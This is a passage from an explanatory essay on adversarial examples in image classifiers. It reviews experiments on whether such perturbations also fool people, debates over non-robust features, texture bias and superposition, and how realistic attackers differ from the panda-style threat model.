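Marcus's sentence about the turtle and the rifle assumes, as many of the critics did, that machines make mistakes no healthy person would make. Until 2018 hardly anyone had tested this. The usual definition of an adversarial example even rules out a test. It covers only pictures that a model gets wrong and a person reads correctly, so a picture that misled people would not count.

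Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, avoided circularity by defining adversarial examples in terms of the mistakes they cause. They took the label people had given the unaltered photograph as correct and counted any other answer to the altered photograph as an error, whether a person or a network gave it. Goodfellow, a co-author, had argued in 2015 against the idea that brains make similar mistakes.

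### Sixty-three milliseconds

Nobody can compute a gradient for a brain, so the team had to hope that patterns designed to fool networks would also fool people. They computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet classifiers at once, since a pattern that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. In front of each classifier they put a "retinal layer", which blurs the image away from the centre of gaze roughly as the eye does, so that the pattern could not depend on detail that people cannot see. The perturbation changed colour values by up to 32 of the 255 steps in an image file, more than thirty times the change made to the panda image, and people could notice it on the screen.

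Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random pattern, and the participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". In other sessions the choice was between spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Guessing would give the right answer 50% of the time. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023), a review of this field, reports that people got only about 75% of the pictures right even without a perturbation. The experimenters kept the exposure short because a small effect is easier to detect when people are already making errors.

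Most participants did worse on the altered pictures than on the originals. Some of that could be due to damage to the picture, so the team also showed photographs with the same perturbation added upside down. This control keeps the strength and texture of the pattern but breaks its match with the photograph. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more mistakes with the perturbation the right way up. In the cat and dog sessions, for example, 22 of 35 participants did worse on those pictures than on the control.

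A second test offered no correct answer. In a cat and dog session, for example, a participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and still have to press "cat" or "dog". For all three pairs of categories, participants chose the label the perturbation aimed at significantly more often than the 50% expected if it had no effect. The bias was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

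The effect is real but small. A later paper from an overlapping team, which seems to analyse the same 38 people, reports that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. The experiment also offered people only related categories, such as spider and snake, which look fairly similar at a glimpse. Elsayed and colleagues say that their perturbations generally do not change people's answers when there is no time limit. The paper does contain an altered cat that looks doglike even when viewed for longer, but the original cat already resembled a dog, and the team did not use the altered image in the experiment.

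### Guessing what the machine said

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people pictures that researchers had made purely to fool machines, and let them look for as long as they liked. They told participants that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the label. Seven of the eight experiments had 200 participants each, and the last had 400.

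In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, people saw 48 of the fooling images made by Nguyen's team, each with the label AlexNet had given it and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Later experiments used television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 106 computer-rendered objects from the team that made the turtle. For most of these, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was never below 81%. They concluded that human intuition is "a surprisingly reliable guide" to how machines misclassify.

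Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often people agreed with the machine on average. The table gives both measures.

| Pictures and choice | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
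| Fooling images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: any digit except the original | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered 3D objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

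The two measures differ most where people had 48 labels to choose from. Random guessing would match the machine on one picture in 48 on average, so a person who matched it on two counted as above chance, despite disagreeing on the other 46. Half of the people who matched on exactly one picture were also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance by this method. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on as many as half of the pictures.

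Still, 10% agreement is nearly five times what guessing would produce. Dujmović and colleagues examined the pictures one by one and found that a few accounted for much of the agreement. One picture labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence. Others share a feature with their label, such as the rows of rectangles in the "computer keyboard" picture, but several other labels fit that feature too. On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

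### Changing the labels and the pictures

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels that obviously did not fit. A picture of a glowing orange curve is more like a volcano than a bagel, so someone who sees nothing in it can still choose "volcano". They tested this by showing ten of the same pictures to 200 new participants, who chose from four labels for each. Half of the participants saw the machine's label beside three random ones and chose it 49.8% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. The other half saw it beside labels that also fitted the picture, such as lighter, missile and table lamp for the orange curve. They chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, barely above chance. AlexNet had assigned its labels with over 99% confidence, although all those alternatives were among the labels it could assign.

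Their other experiments, again with 200 people each, varied the pictures. Nguyen's team had made several fooling images for each category, and agreement depended heavily on which one people saw. Agreement was far above 25% for the images that an earlier group had judged most like their labels and below 25% for those judged least like them, although AlexNet was equally confident about both. The experimenters also computed new static-like images and asked people to find, for example, the robin among three of them. People did no better than guessing overall, and no single image scored above chance.

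The last experiment used 20 pictures that at least nine out of ten networks had labelled alike. People found these pictures no easier to decipher, though they should have been easier if people and networks respond to the same things. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were plausible.

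Dujmović and colleagues deliberately made some of these conditions hard. They picked rival labels that looked to them like the picture, and they chose the worst pictures because people had already found them unconvincing. A low score under those conditions does not invalidate the 74% result. Together, the results suggest that people can often tell which broad category a fooling image resembles, but seldom which member of that category a network will name.

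### Looking like a bagel and looking to be one

A person can guess a machine's label correctly without making the machine's mistake, just as a parent can work out that a toddler's "moon" means a street lamp without taking the lamp for the moon. Zhou and Firestone anticipated this objection, and in one experiment they did not mention the machine in the instructions and asked only "What is this?" Average agreement hardly changed, at 10.0% instead of 10.1%. But participants still had to choose one of 48 labels and could not answer that the image showed nothing in particular.

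Two other experiments, one with altered digits and one in which people had to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, went further and left the right answer out of the options. They can show whether people see a faint resemblance, but not whether people make an error in the ordinary sense, because the participants had no way to answer correctly.

Zhou and Firestone argue that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Some fooling images look more like bagels or pinwheels than baseballs, but nobody mistakes them for bagels. A classifier cannot express this difference, because it must assign its percentages to the labels on its list. On this view, part of the strangeness of the fooling images comes from the form of the answer rather than from how the network processes the picture. The argument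 works well for the pictures with stripes and colours, but it does not explain the static that people could not make sense of.

They did not extend the claim to the panda, because they doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even with only two labels to choose from. They thought this mattered less than it seems, for two reasons. The faint patterns added to such pictures often stop working when someone rotates or resizes the picture, and people may miss them because of the limits of their eyes, not because of how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that eyesight might matter for some pictures but did not think it was the main explanation, since many attacks rely on changes that are easy to see, such as a new colour or an odd pose.

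Zhou and Firestone became more careful between the preprint of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* and its publication in 2019. The later version says that the challenge adversarial images pose to the similarity of people and machines "may not be as simple as it appears", and that there may be other reasons to doubt the similarity.

### Small changes and all the time in the world

Five years after the 63-millisecond experiment, several of the same researchers removed its two main weaknesses, the large perturbations and the brief glimpse. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, with perturbations of 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Participants had to choose which version looked more like some category. Because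 both versions came from one photograph, its obvious content could not decide the answer, and someone who ignored the perturbations would pick each version half the time.

The team ran three main experiments of this kind, with about 390 people in each:

- In one, both pictures showed, for instance, a cat, and the team had altered one to raise the networks' "cat" score and the other to lower it.
- In another, the photograph showed something else, and people chose between a version altered towards "cat" and a control with the same perturbation flipped left to right.
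- In the third, the team altered one copy of a photograph towards "cat" and the other towards, say, "truck", and asked people in alternating blocks of trials which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck.

In all three designs, people leaned in the direction the networks predicted. The bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above an even split in the first design and 5 to 7 points in the other two. It grew with the size of the perturbation but was already measurable at two steps. The third design is the most convincing because the same pair of pictures produced different choices depending on the question, which a preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain.

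The team admits that its questions were odd. A participant might have to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. When people only had to name what was in a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors, even with a perturbation of 16 steps.

Veerabadran and colleagues also gave the same test to a network they had not used to compute the perturbations, so neither the network nor the people faced an attack tailored to them. In the third design, with perturbations of two steps, people made the choice the perturbation was designed to produce on 52% of trials, and the network did so on 85.3%. One simple reading is that the perturbation determines the answer on some trials and the choice is random on the rest. It would then determine the answer on about 4% of trials for people and 71% for the network.

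These changes were therefore not strictly "irrelevant" to people, the word Mitchell had used in her definition. But a person who leans towards one omelette on one trial in twenty-five is affected far less than a classifier that switches from the right answer to a wrong one. The team's explanation for the overlap is that people and networks both pick up subtle statistical regularities in natural pictures, but differ greatly in how much weight they give these relative to the obvious content.

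### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos state the critics' contrast in a refutable form. They start with a photograph of bananas and allow each colour value to change by at most 1% of its range. ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, then labels the bananas a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on the perturbation. They conjecture that no change of that size would make a person answer "crocodile". They would accept this as refuted if people choosing between "banana" and "crocodile" answered "crocodile" after looking straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

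None of the experiments described so far meets that standard. The 2018 perturbations were about twelve times too large, the exposures too short and the categories too similar. The 2023 study used small enough perturbations at its lowest setting, but it measured which of two versions people preferred and did not change what they said the picture showed. Wichmann and Geirhos also reject the comparison with visual illusions. An illusion depends on a particular arrangement of shapes, whereas an attacker can start from any photograph and choose almost any wrong answer.

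They concede that the strict answer is unknown, because an attacker who fools a network usually has its weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a person. This affects how much the contrast between people and networks can show. Elsayed and colleagues had noted that their results fit two explanations. People with time to look may be more robust, perhaps because the brain's many feedback connections correct a first impression. Or people may be just as vulnerable to patterns computed for their own brains, and patterns computed for networks may not carry over to people. The second explanation is hard to test, but the 52% and 85.3% figures are still informative because neither came from a tailored attack.

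Image changes affect people more when they are computed with networks that better model human vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks that had gone through adversarial training. A precisely aimed change can still flip these networks' answers, so if they are good models of human vision, people should have the same undiscovered weakness. The computed changes strongly disrupted what people reported seeing, or moved it to a category the researchers had chosen, while random noise of the same overall size did not affect people's reports.

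Gaziv and colleagues allowed larger changes than the crocodile conjecture does. They capped the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, at 30. If their pictures had the usual 150,528 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical value could move by about 20 steps out of 255, nearly eight times what Wichmann and Geirhos allow. It is also unclear whether the people in this experiment made a mistake. If most people who study an altered photograph see a different animal, they may be describing the new picture correctly, in which case the original label is no longer a fair standard.

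People and networks therefore do respond differently to the faintest changes. A tiny computed perturbation can make a network confidently name the wrong object in almost any photograph, and nobody has produced the same effect in people who have time to look. But the evidence does not support the broader claim that the patterns behind these errors mean nothing to people. It also does not rule out that larger changes, designed using a good enough model of human vision, would often mislead people.

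### Networks that resist attack

Adversarial training might be expected to eliminate the contrast by giving networks categories more like ours. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched the output of an image-generating program, rather than perturbing photographs, for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, one giving "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They collected 1,008 such pictures across eight categories. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

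The four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, about the 50% expected by chance. A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not just guessing. Agreement with the classifiers stayed near 50% even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

This is less damning than it sounds. The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture, so whichever label a person chose matched exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much better than its rivals, but none did.

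The comparison with 17 other adversarially trained classifiers is more informative because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures came from a search for disagreement between classifiers of this kind, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. Reznik and colleagues also cite research from 2025 and 2026 in which adversarially trained networks matched biological vision better than ordinary ones in some respects. For example, images computed from them were better at controlling the activity of brain cells. Among the 17 classifiers, however, the ones that best withstood attack agreed with people no more often than the others.

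## What is a network responding to when it is fooled?

A critic who says that a fooled network "sees nothing" usually means that the perturbation is noise that happens to push the scores the wrong way. Veerabadran and colleagues thought instead that networks pick up faint regularities in natural pictures. If so, the pattern that makes a network call a cat a dog contains something found in real pictures of dogs.

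If networks respond to meaningless quirks, better training should remove most of the quirks and the attacks that rely on them. If they respond to real information, a network trained only to be accurate will keep using that information, however well it is trained. In 2019 a team at MIT found a way to test the two explanations.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that it averages zero over all pictures and has a variance of one. A score for how furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is a score for some pattern that nobody has a word for. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they compare two quantities:

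usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach

Here x is the picture and δ is any perturbation within the allowed size. A useful feature tends to have the same sign as the label, so its first average is above zero. A robust feature's second average is also above zero. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can make its sign disagree with the correct label.

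Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs (+1) from cats (−1). One feature measures a patch near the ear that is 20 brightness steps lighter than mid-grey in most dog pictures and 20 steps darker in most cat pictures. Dividing the difference by 20 gives +1 or −1. The feature's usefulness is the share of pictures it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so if it is right in 90% of pictures, its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Another feature measures a faint pattern across thousands of pixels that is only one step lighter for dogs and one step darker for cats. If it is right in 95% of pictures, its usefulness is 0.9.

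Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by two steps. For a typical dog, the ear feature falls from 1 to 0.9, while the faint pattern falls from 1 to −1. The robust usefulness of the ear is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and that of the pattern is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. If the classifier weights each feature by its usefulness, the dog's score falls from 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 to 0.72 − 0.9 = −0.18, so the classifier labels the image a cat, though anyone looking at the ear still sees a dog.

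The small changes add up here as they do in the linear explanation of the panda. Ilyas and colleagues add that the network gives weight to such a fragile pattern because it predicts the label slightly better than the ear does.

A feature is "non-robust" if a small change to the input can reverse it, whether or not people can see the feature. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, instead explains the word by people's inability to recognise such features. The two properties tend to occur together. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes these features as generally looking like noise to people when researchers isolate them.

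### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It had four steps:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the collection.
2. For each training picture, they chose another class and computed a perturbation that made the network give that label. The perturbations were faint, equivalent to about two steps out of 255 on every colour value.
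3. They relabelled each altered picture with the class they had aimed for. A picture that anyone would call a cat might now have the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and labels alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They either chose a new label at random for each picture or gave every class the label of the next one on the list, so that all birds became "cat" and all cats became "deer". They also ran both versions on a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

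| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with every class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original categories in that subset are dog breeds, so a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58% unless the test pictures were balanced.

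The 43.7% result is the most informative, although it is the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10. In that version, the visible content of the training pictures always points to the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animals would learn that cats are called "deer", and would then get nearly every ordinary picture wrong. If the perturbations were quirks of the first network that ordinary photographs lack, learning them wouldn't help the new network classify those photographs either. The only thing connecting the label "deer" with real deer was the faint pattern added to the cats. Since the new network recognised many real deer, real deer must have the pattern too.

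Ilyas and colleagues also found that the new network followed the visible animals on 16.2% of test pictures, for example by calling an ordinary cat a deer. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network, whose answers seldom change when a picture is faintly altered. This time the new network followed the visible animals on 65.5% of test pictures and labelled only 5.8% correctly. The relabelling procedure therefore produces accurate networks only when the perturbations contain non-robust features.

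The result also suggests why a perturbation computed for one network often works on another. Networks trained on similar pictures are likely to find the same fragile patterns. The team trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Taking the fragile features out

In a companion experiment, the team tried to remove non-robust features from the training pictures. For each picture, they started from an unrelated photograph and altered it until an adversarially trained network responded to it internally as it did to the original. They gave the altered photograph the original's label, then trained a new network on these pictures without showing it any attacks.

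Under a faint attack, the new network still got 48.2% of test pictures right, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original photographs. On ordinary pictures, the new network scored 85.4% and the other 95.3%. A third network, trained on pictures built from an ordinary network's responses, scored 87.7% on ordinary pictures and under 1% when attacked.

Changing only the pictures therefore changed how easily the network was fooled, so the training method cannot be the sole cause. But adversarial training did much better, at 82.5% under the same attack, so the method could still explain much of the vulnerability. Communications of the ACM quotes both sides of this argument. Ilyas spoke of "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models", while Oscar Deniz, a Spanish researcher, said the problem lay "not in the data, but in the current forms of machine learning".

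### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of comments on the MIT paper that the online journal Distill published in August 2019. The sharpest challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and changed the attack so that it pushed the target network towards a wrong label while keeping the other ten correct. He meant this to remove anything that networks in general would recognise as the wrong class.

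The new attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the standard method. But on a newly trained network, Nakkiran's perturbations produced the intended label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. He then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on his pictures got 2.5% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on standard adversarial examples, and followed the visible objects 75.9% of the time. It had learned nothing about the real classes from his perturbations, as the "it sees nothing" explanation predicts.

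Nakkiran also built a classification problem with no fragile pattern for a network to find. The pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after a single pass through the training set, the network was robust. In this case the vulnerability came from memorising errors, and better training would fix it.

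In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), one of two comments on weak points in the reasoning, Gabriel Goh of OpenAI found that with random target labels, a perturbation can carry a little robust information. Visible features may therefore account for some of the 63.3% accuracy. The version that shifts every label to the next class prevents this, because its robust features point to the wrong label.

The second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, concerns the definition. Adding the ear feature from the example above to a meaningless quantity that an attacker can easily change gives a sum that counts as useful and non-robust, although only the ear helps. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but reply that such a feature would have made their experiment fail. The attack would have changed only the meaningless part, so the ear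 would have stayed attached to the wrong label and the new network would have learned the wrong answer.

Eric Wallace, another commenter, proposed that the new network was copying the first one through its mistaken labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the result holds even when the two networks have different designs, so the features the networks use must be passing between them. They gave the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that label learns the link between green and frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. The two explanations differ less than they seem to, since the copying Wallace described would help on ordinary photographs only if the copied patterns were useful there.

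The MIT team said their claim was that fixing bugs will not be enough. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, though their title can easily be read that way. Nakkiran's results are compatible with their claim, and his standard attack reproduced their main finding at a lower accuracy.

### The cat with elephant skin

The relabelling experiment shows that fragile patterns carry information, but not what those patterns are. Texture is an obvious candidate, and Piekniewski had guessed in 2016 that networks respond to disconnected textures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely more on texture than on shape. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were the standard design for image classifiers at the time.

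Robert Geirhos and his colleagues used a program that repaints one photograph in the style of another. In their best-known picture, a cat keeps its outline but has the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and none of its top three answers was a cat. The team made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and showed them to people and to four networks. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories.

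Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The team notes that many of the repainted pictures were hard for people and networks alike.

The preference for texture comes partly from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, up from 22% when trained on ordinary ImageNet. In ordinary ImageNet, by contrast, small details are often enough to identify a picture. A network that could use only patches of nine by nine pixels had the right label among its top five answers 70% of the time.

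The elephant-skin experiment is evidence about a different kind of mistake, in which a network responds to something that people also see but consider less important. Elephant skin is not a non-robust feature in the sense used above, because anyone can see it and a change of two brightness steps would not erase it. The team also did not compute the cat picture to fool a particular network. The experiment fits "it sees something we do not" only loosely, since people do see the skin and still say "cat".

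Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the word "texture" in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that forcing a choice between two conflicting clues confounds the measurement, so they instead suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and compared the effects on people and networks. They found that CNNs rely mostly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts, and that modern training methods and designs reduce this reliance considerably. Reliance also varied by field, with medical imaging models relying more on colour and satellite imaging models more on texture.

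The two experiments measure different things, so both sets of results can be right. One tests which clue a network follows when clues conflict, and the other tests which clue it can't do without. Both also show that the older networks depend heavily on small regions of a picture. But the cat is not proof that image networks in general respond only to texture.

### Many features in few dimensions

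A more recent explanation is based on a network's features, meaning the things it represents internally, such as a wheel or a colour. A layer describes each picture with a fixed list of numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers define. Networks often need more features than a layer has numbers. ResNet-18, for example, has to tell 1,000 ImageNet classes apart using 512 numbers. It can do this only by letting some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

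Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain how an attacker can exploit overlap between the directions a network uses to represent features. Suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with each of a hundred others. An ordinary picture might fully activate three of those, which adds 0.3 to the reading for "wheel", and the network can learn to ignore a reading that small. An attacker who activates all hundred by 0.1 each adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real wheel would.

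Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units. Making features rarer in the training data led the networks to pack in more of them, and networks that packed in more were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training led networks to pack in fewer features.

Their evidence from a real classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can yet measure or set the amount of superposition in such a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the first one's activity down into separate features. It reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last block of layers from 126 to 351. This fits their account, but an attack that added many real, faint patterns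 of the wrong class might also raise the number.

The link between robustness and packing is also less regular than their toy networks suggested. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduces superposition when the task is hard for the size of the network, but can increase the number of features when the task is easy. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines superposition with the MIT account, proposing that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features because each one an attacker can flip adds to the training error and because these features interfere more with others.

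The most detailed test so far is *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025). In their toy classifiers, they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features alone, and a standard search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction. When they gave a network enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The arrangement of features also explained when attacks carried over between networks. When the training data allowed each network to arrange its features differently, 5% of attacks carried over, compared with 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them.

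They then trained vision transformers, a newer design than CNNs, on CIFAR-10 and other photograph collections, narrowing the last layer before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", roughly as expected from the overlaps. Across attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 when the network had two dimensions for its ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

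The explanation is limited because the networks with ten dimensions were still open to attack, and overlap between the classes accounted for little of the pattern. The two-dimensional networks, where the theory worked best, classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional networks. The team found a similar effect without the artificial narrowing when a common training setting that keeps weights small was strong enough to make a network use few dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it.

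The experiments are consistent with both the MIT account and superposition, which Gorton and Lewis present as an alternative to it. Ilyas and colleagues made a network harder to fool by changing only the pictures, and the toy experiments did so by changing only how densely features were packed. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that a feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

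### Which explanation fits which network

When an attack follows the gradient to fool an ordinary classifier trained on labelled photographs, as in the panda and ostrich examples, the best-supported explanation is that the network is responding to non-robust features, which are real patterns that people do not use. The evidence comes from an experiment that tested a clear prediction, and a critic reproduced the result. The 2026 study of biomedical images found that the explanation also applies beyond everyday photographs.

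That conclusion does not extend to every attack or network. "Bug" is the better word if an attacker tunes a perturbation to one network's peculiarities, or if a network has memorised wrong labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that do not. Superposition is a well-established cause of adversarial examples in toy networks and in classifiers with very few dimensions, and a plausible contributor in larger networks.

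Fooling images need a different explanation, because the relabelling experiment started from photographs of real objects. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the fact that the set of pictures a network places in a category is very high-dimensional. A set that large could easily include static as well as altered photographs, though this is still a proposal. The paper also notes that adversarial examples exist among natural-looking pictures, so a lack of training on strange inputs cannot be the whole explanation. The stop-sign stickers and the turtle's surface are also uncertain cases, because those changes were much larger than the ones in the MIT experiment.

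It is also unclear how much non-robust features matter to networks that learn without labels. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites 2023 research arguing that such features are shortcuts that help only networks trained on labelled examples. The paper itself finds that adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones on some unaltered test photographs, and it attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks.

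## Do the attacks tell us how machines fail when nobody attacks them?

Knowing why a computed change fools a classifier does not show how often the classifier will be wrong when nobody is trying to fool it. The critics cared most about everyday errors. Marcus worried about answers that people cannot trust, and Mitchell worried that people would let AI systems act on their own too often. Both used attacks as part of their evidence, but an attack shows only that someone can make a system fail.

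### One classifier, two scores

Suppose a website uses a classifier to sort 10,000 photographs a day. The classifier correctly labels 99% of ordinary pictures and 0% of the pictures that an attacker has altered to defeat it. On a day without attackers, it makes 100 mistakes. If attackers send ten of the 10,000 pictures, it makes about 110 mistakes, and if they send 1,000, it makes 1,090. Its worst-case score is 0% in all three cases, so the owner can't use that score to predict how many mistakes it will make.

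Suppose the owner switches to a classifier that gets 90% of ordinary pictures right and 60% of altered ones. This classifier is far more robust, but on a day without attackers it makes 1,000 mistakes, ten times as many as the old one. It is the better choice only if attackers send more than about 13% of the pictures. In the extreme case, a program that labels everything "panda" gives an answer that no perturbation can change, but it mislabels every picture of anything else.

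Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish average-case from worst-case performance mathematically. Average-case performance is the classifier's accuracy averaged over the kinds of damage a picture might suffer, such as blur or snow, weighted by how often each occurs. Worst-case performance is the minimum over all small changes, however unlikely. A computed perturbation that would never arise by chance can therefore determine the worst-case result while barely affecting the average.

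The website's 99% is also an incomplete measure of average-case reliability. Test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so a high score on them may be weak evidence of how well a system handles fog or an odd camera angle. The critics could therefore be right that these systems are unreliable in everyday use, but they needed evidence from everyday inputs.

### What a real attacker would do

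The panda experiment is unusual even as a model of an attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers by what they can change. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. A spammer can design an image from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone can show it anything.

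In the panda setting, by contrast, the attacker has to start from a picture someone else chose and change it so slightly that nobody can tell. Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, looked for a real product whose attackers would face that limit and were "unable to find a compelling example". They also doubted that anyone who wanted to cause a crash would bother with computed stickers. Putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

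None of this makes classifiers more secure. An attacker who is free to make obvious changes can fool a classifier more easily, as Gilmer and colleagues showed with the best defended classifier for handwritten digits. Other researchers had failed to break its defence within the limit it was built for, on how much any single pixel can change, though small changes measured in other ways had already defeated it. When Gilmer and colleagues altered the background around each digit freely, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the digits at a random angle, which required no access to the classifier's weights, and typically found an error within six tries.

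An attacker may not need to alter anything. In the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary pictures and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. This works against any classifier that makes mistakes, so a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes the attack easier.

In a separate passage, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' view that a classifier with more errors should be easier to attack. He argued that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, produces pictures from a set so small that random sampling would never find one, yet most undefended classifiers get nearly all of them wrong. He also thought it unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is always present or that one never is.

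### Errors in random noise

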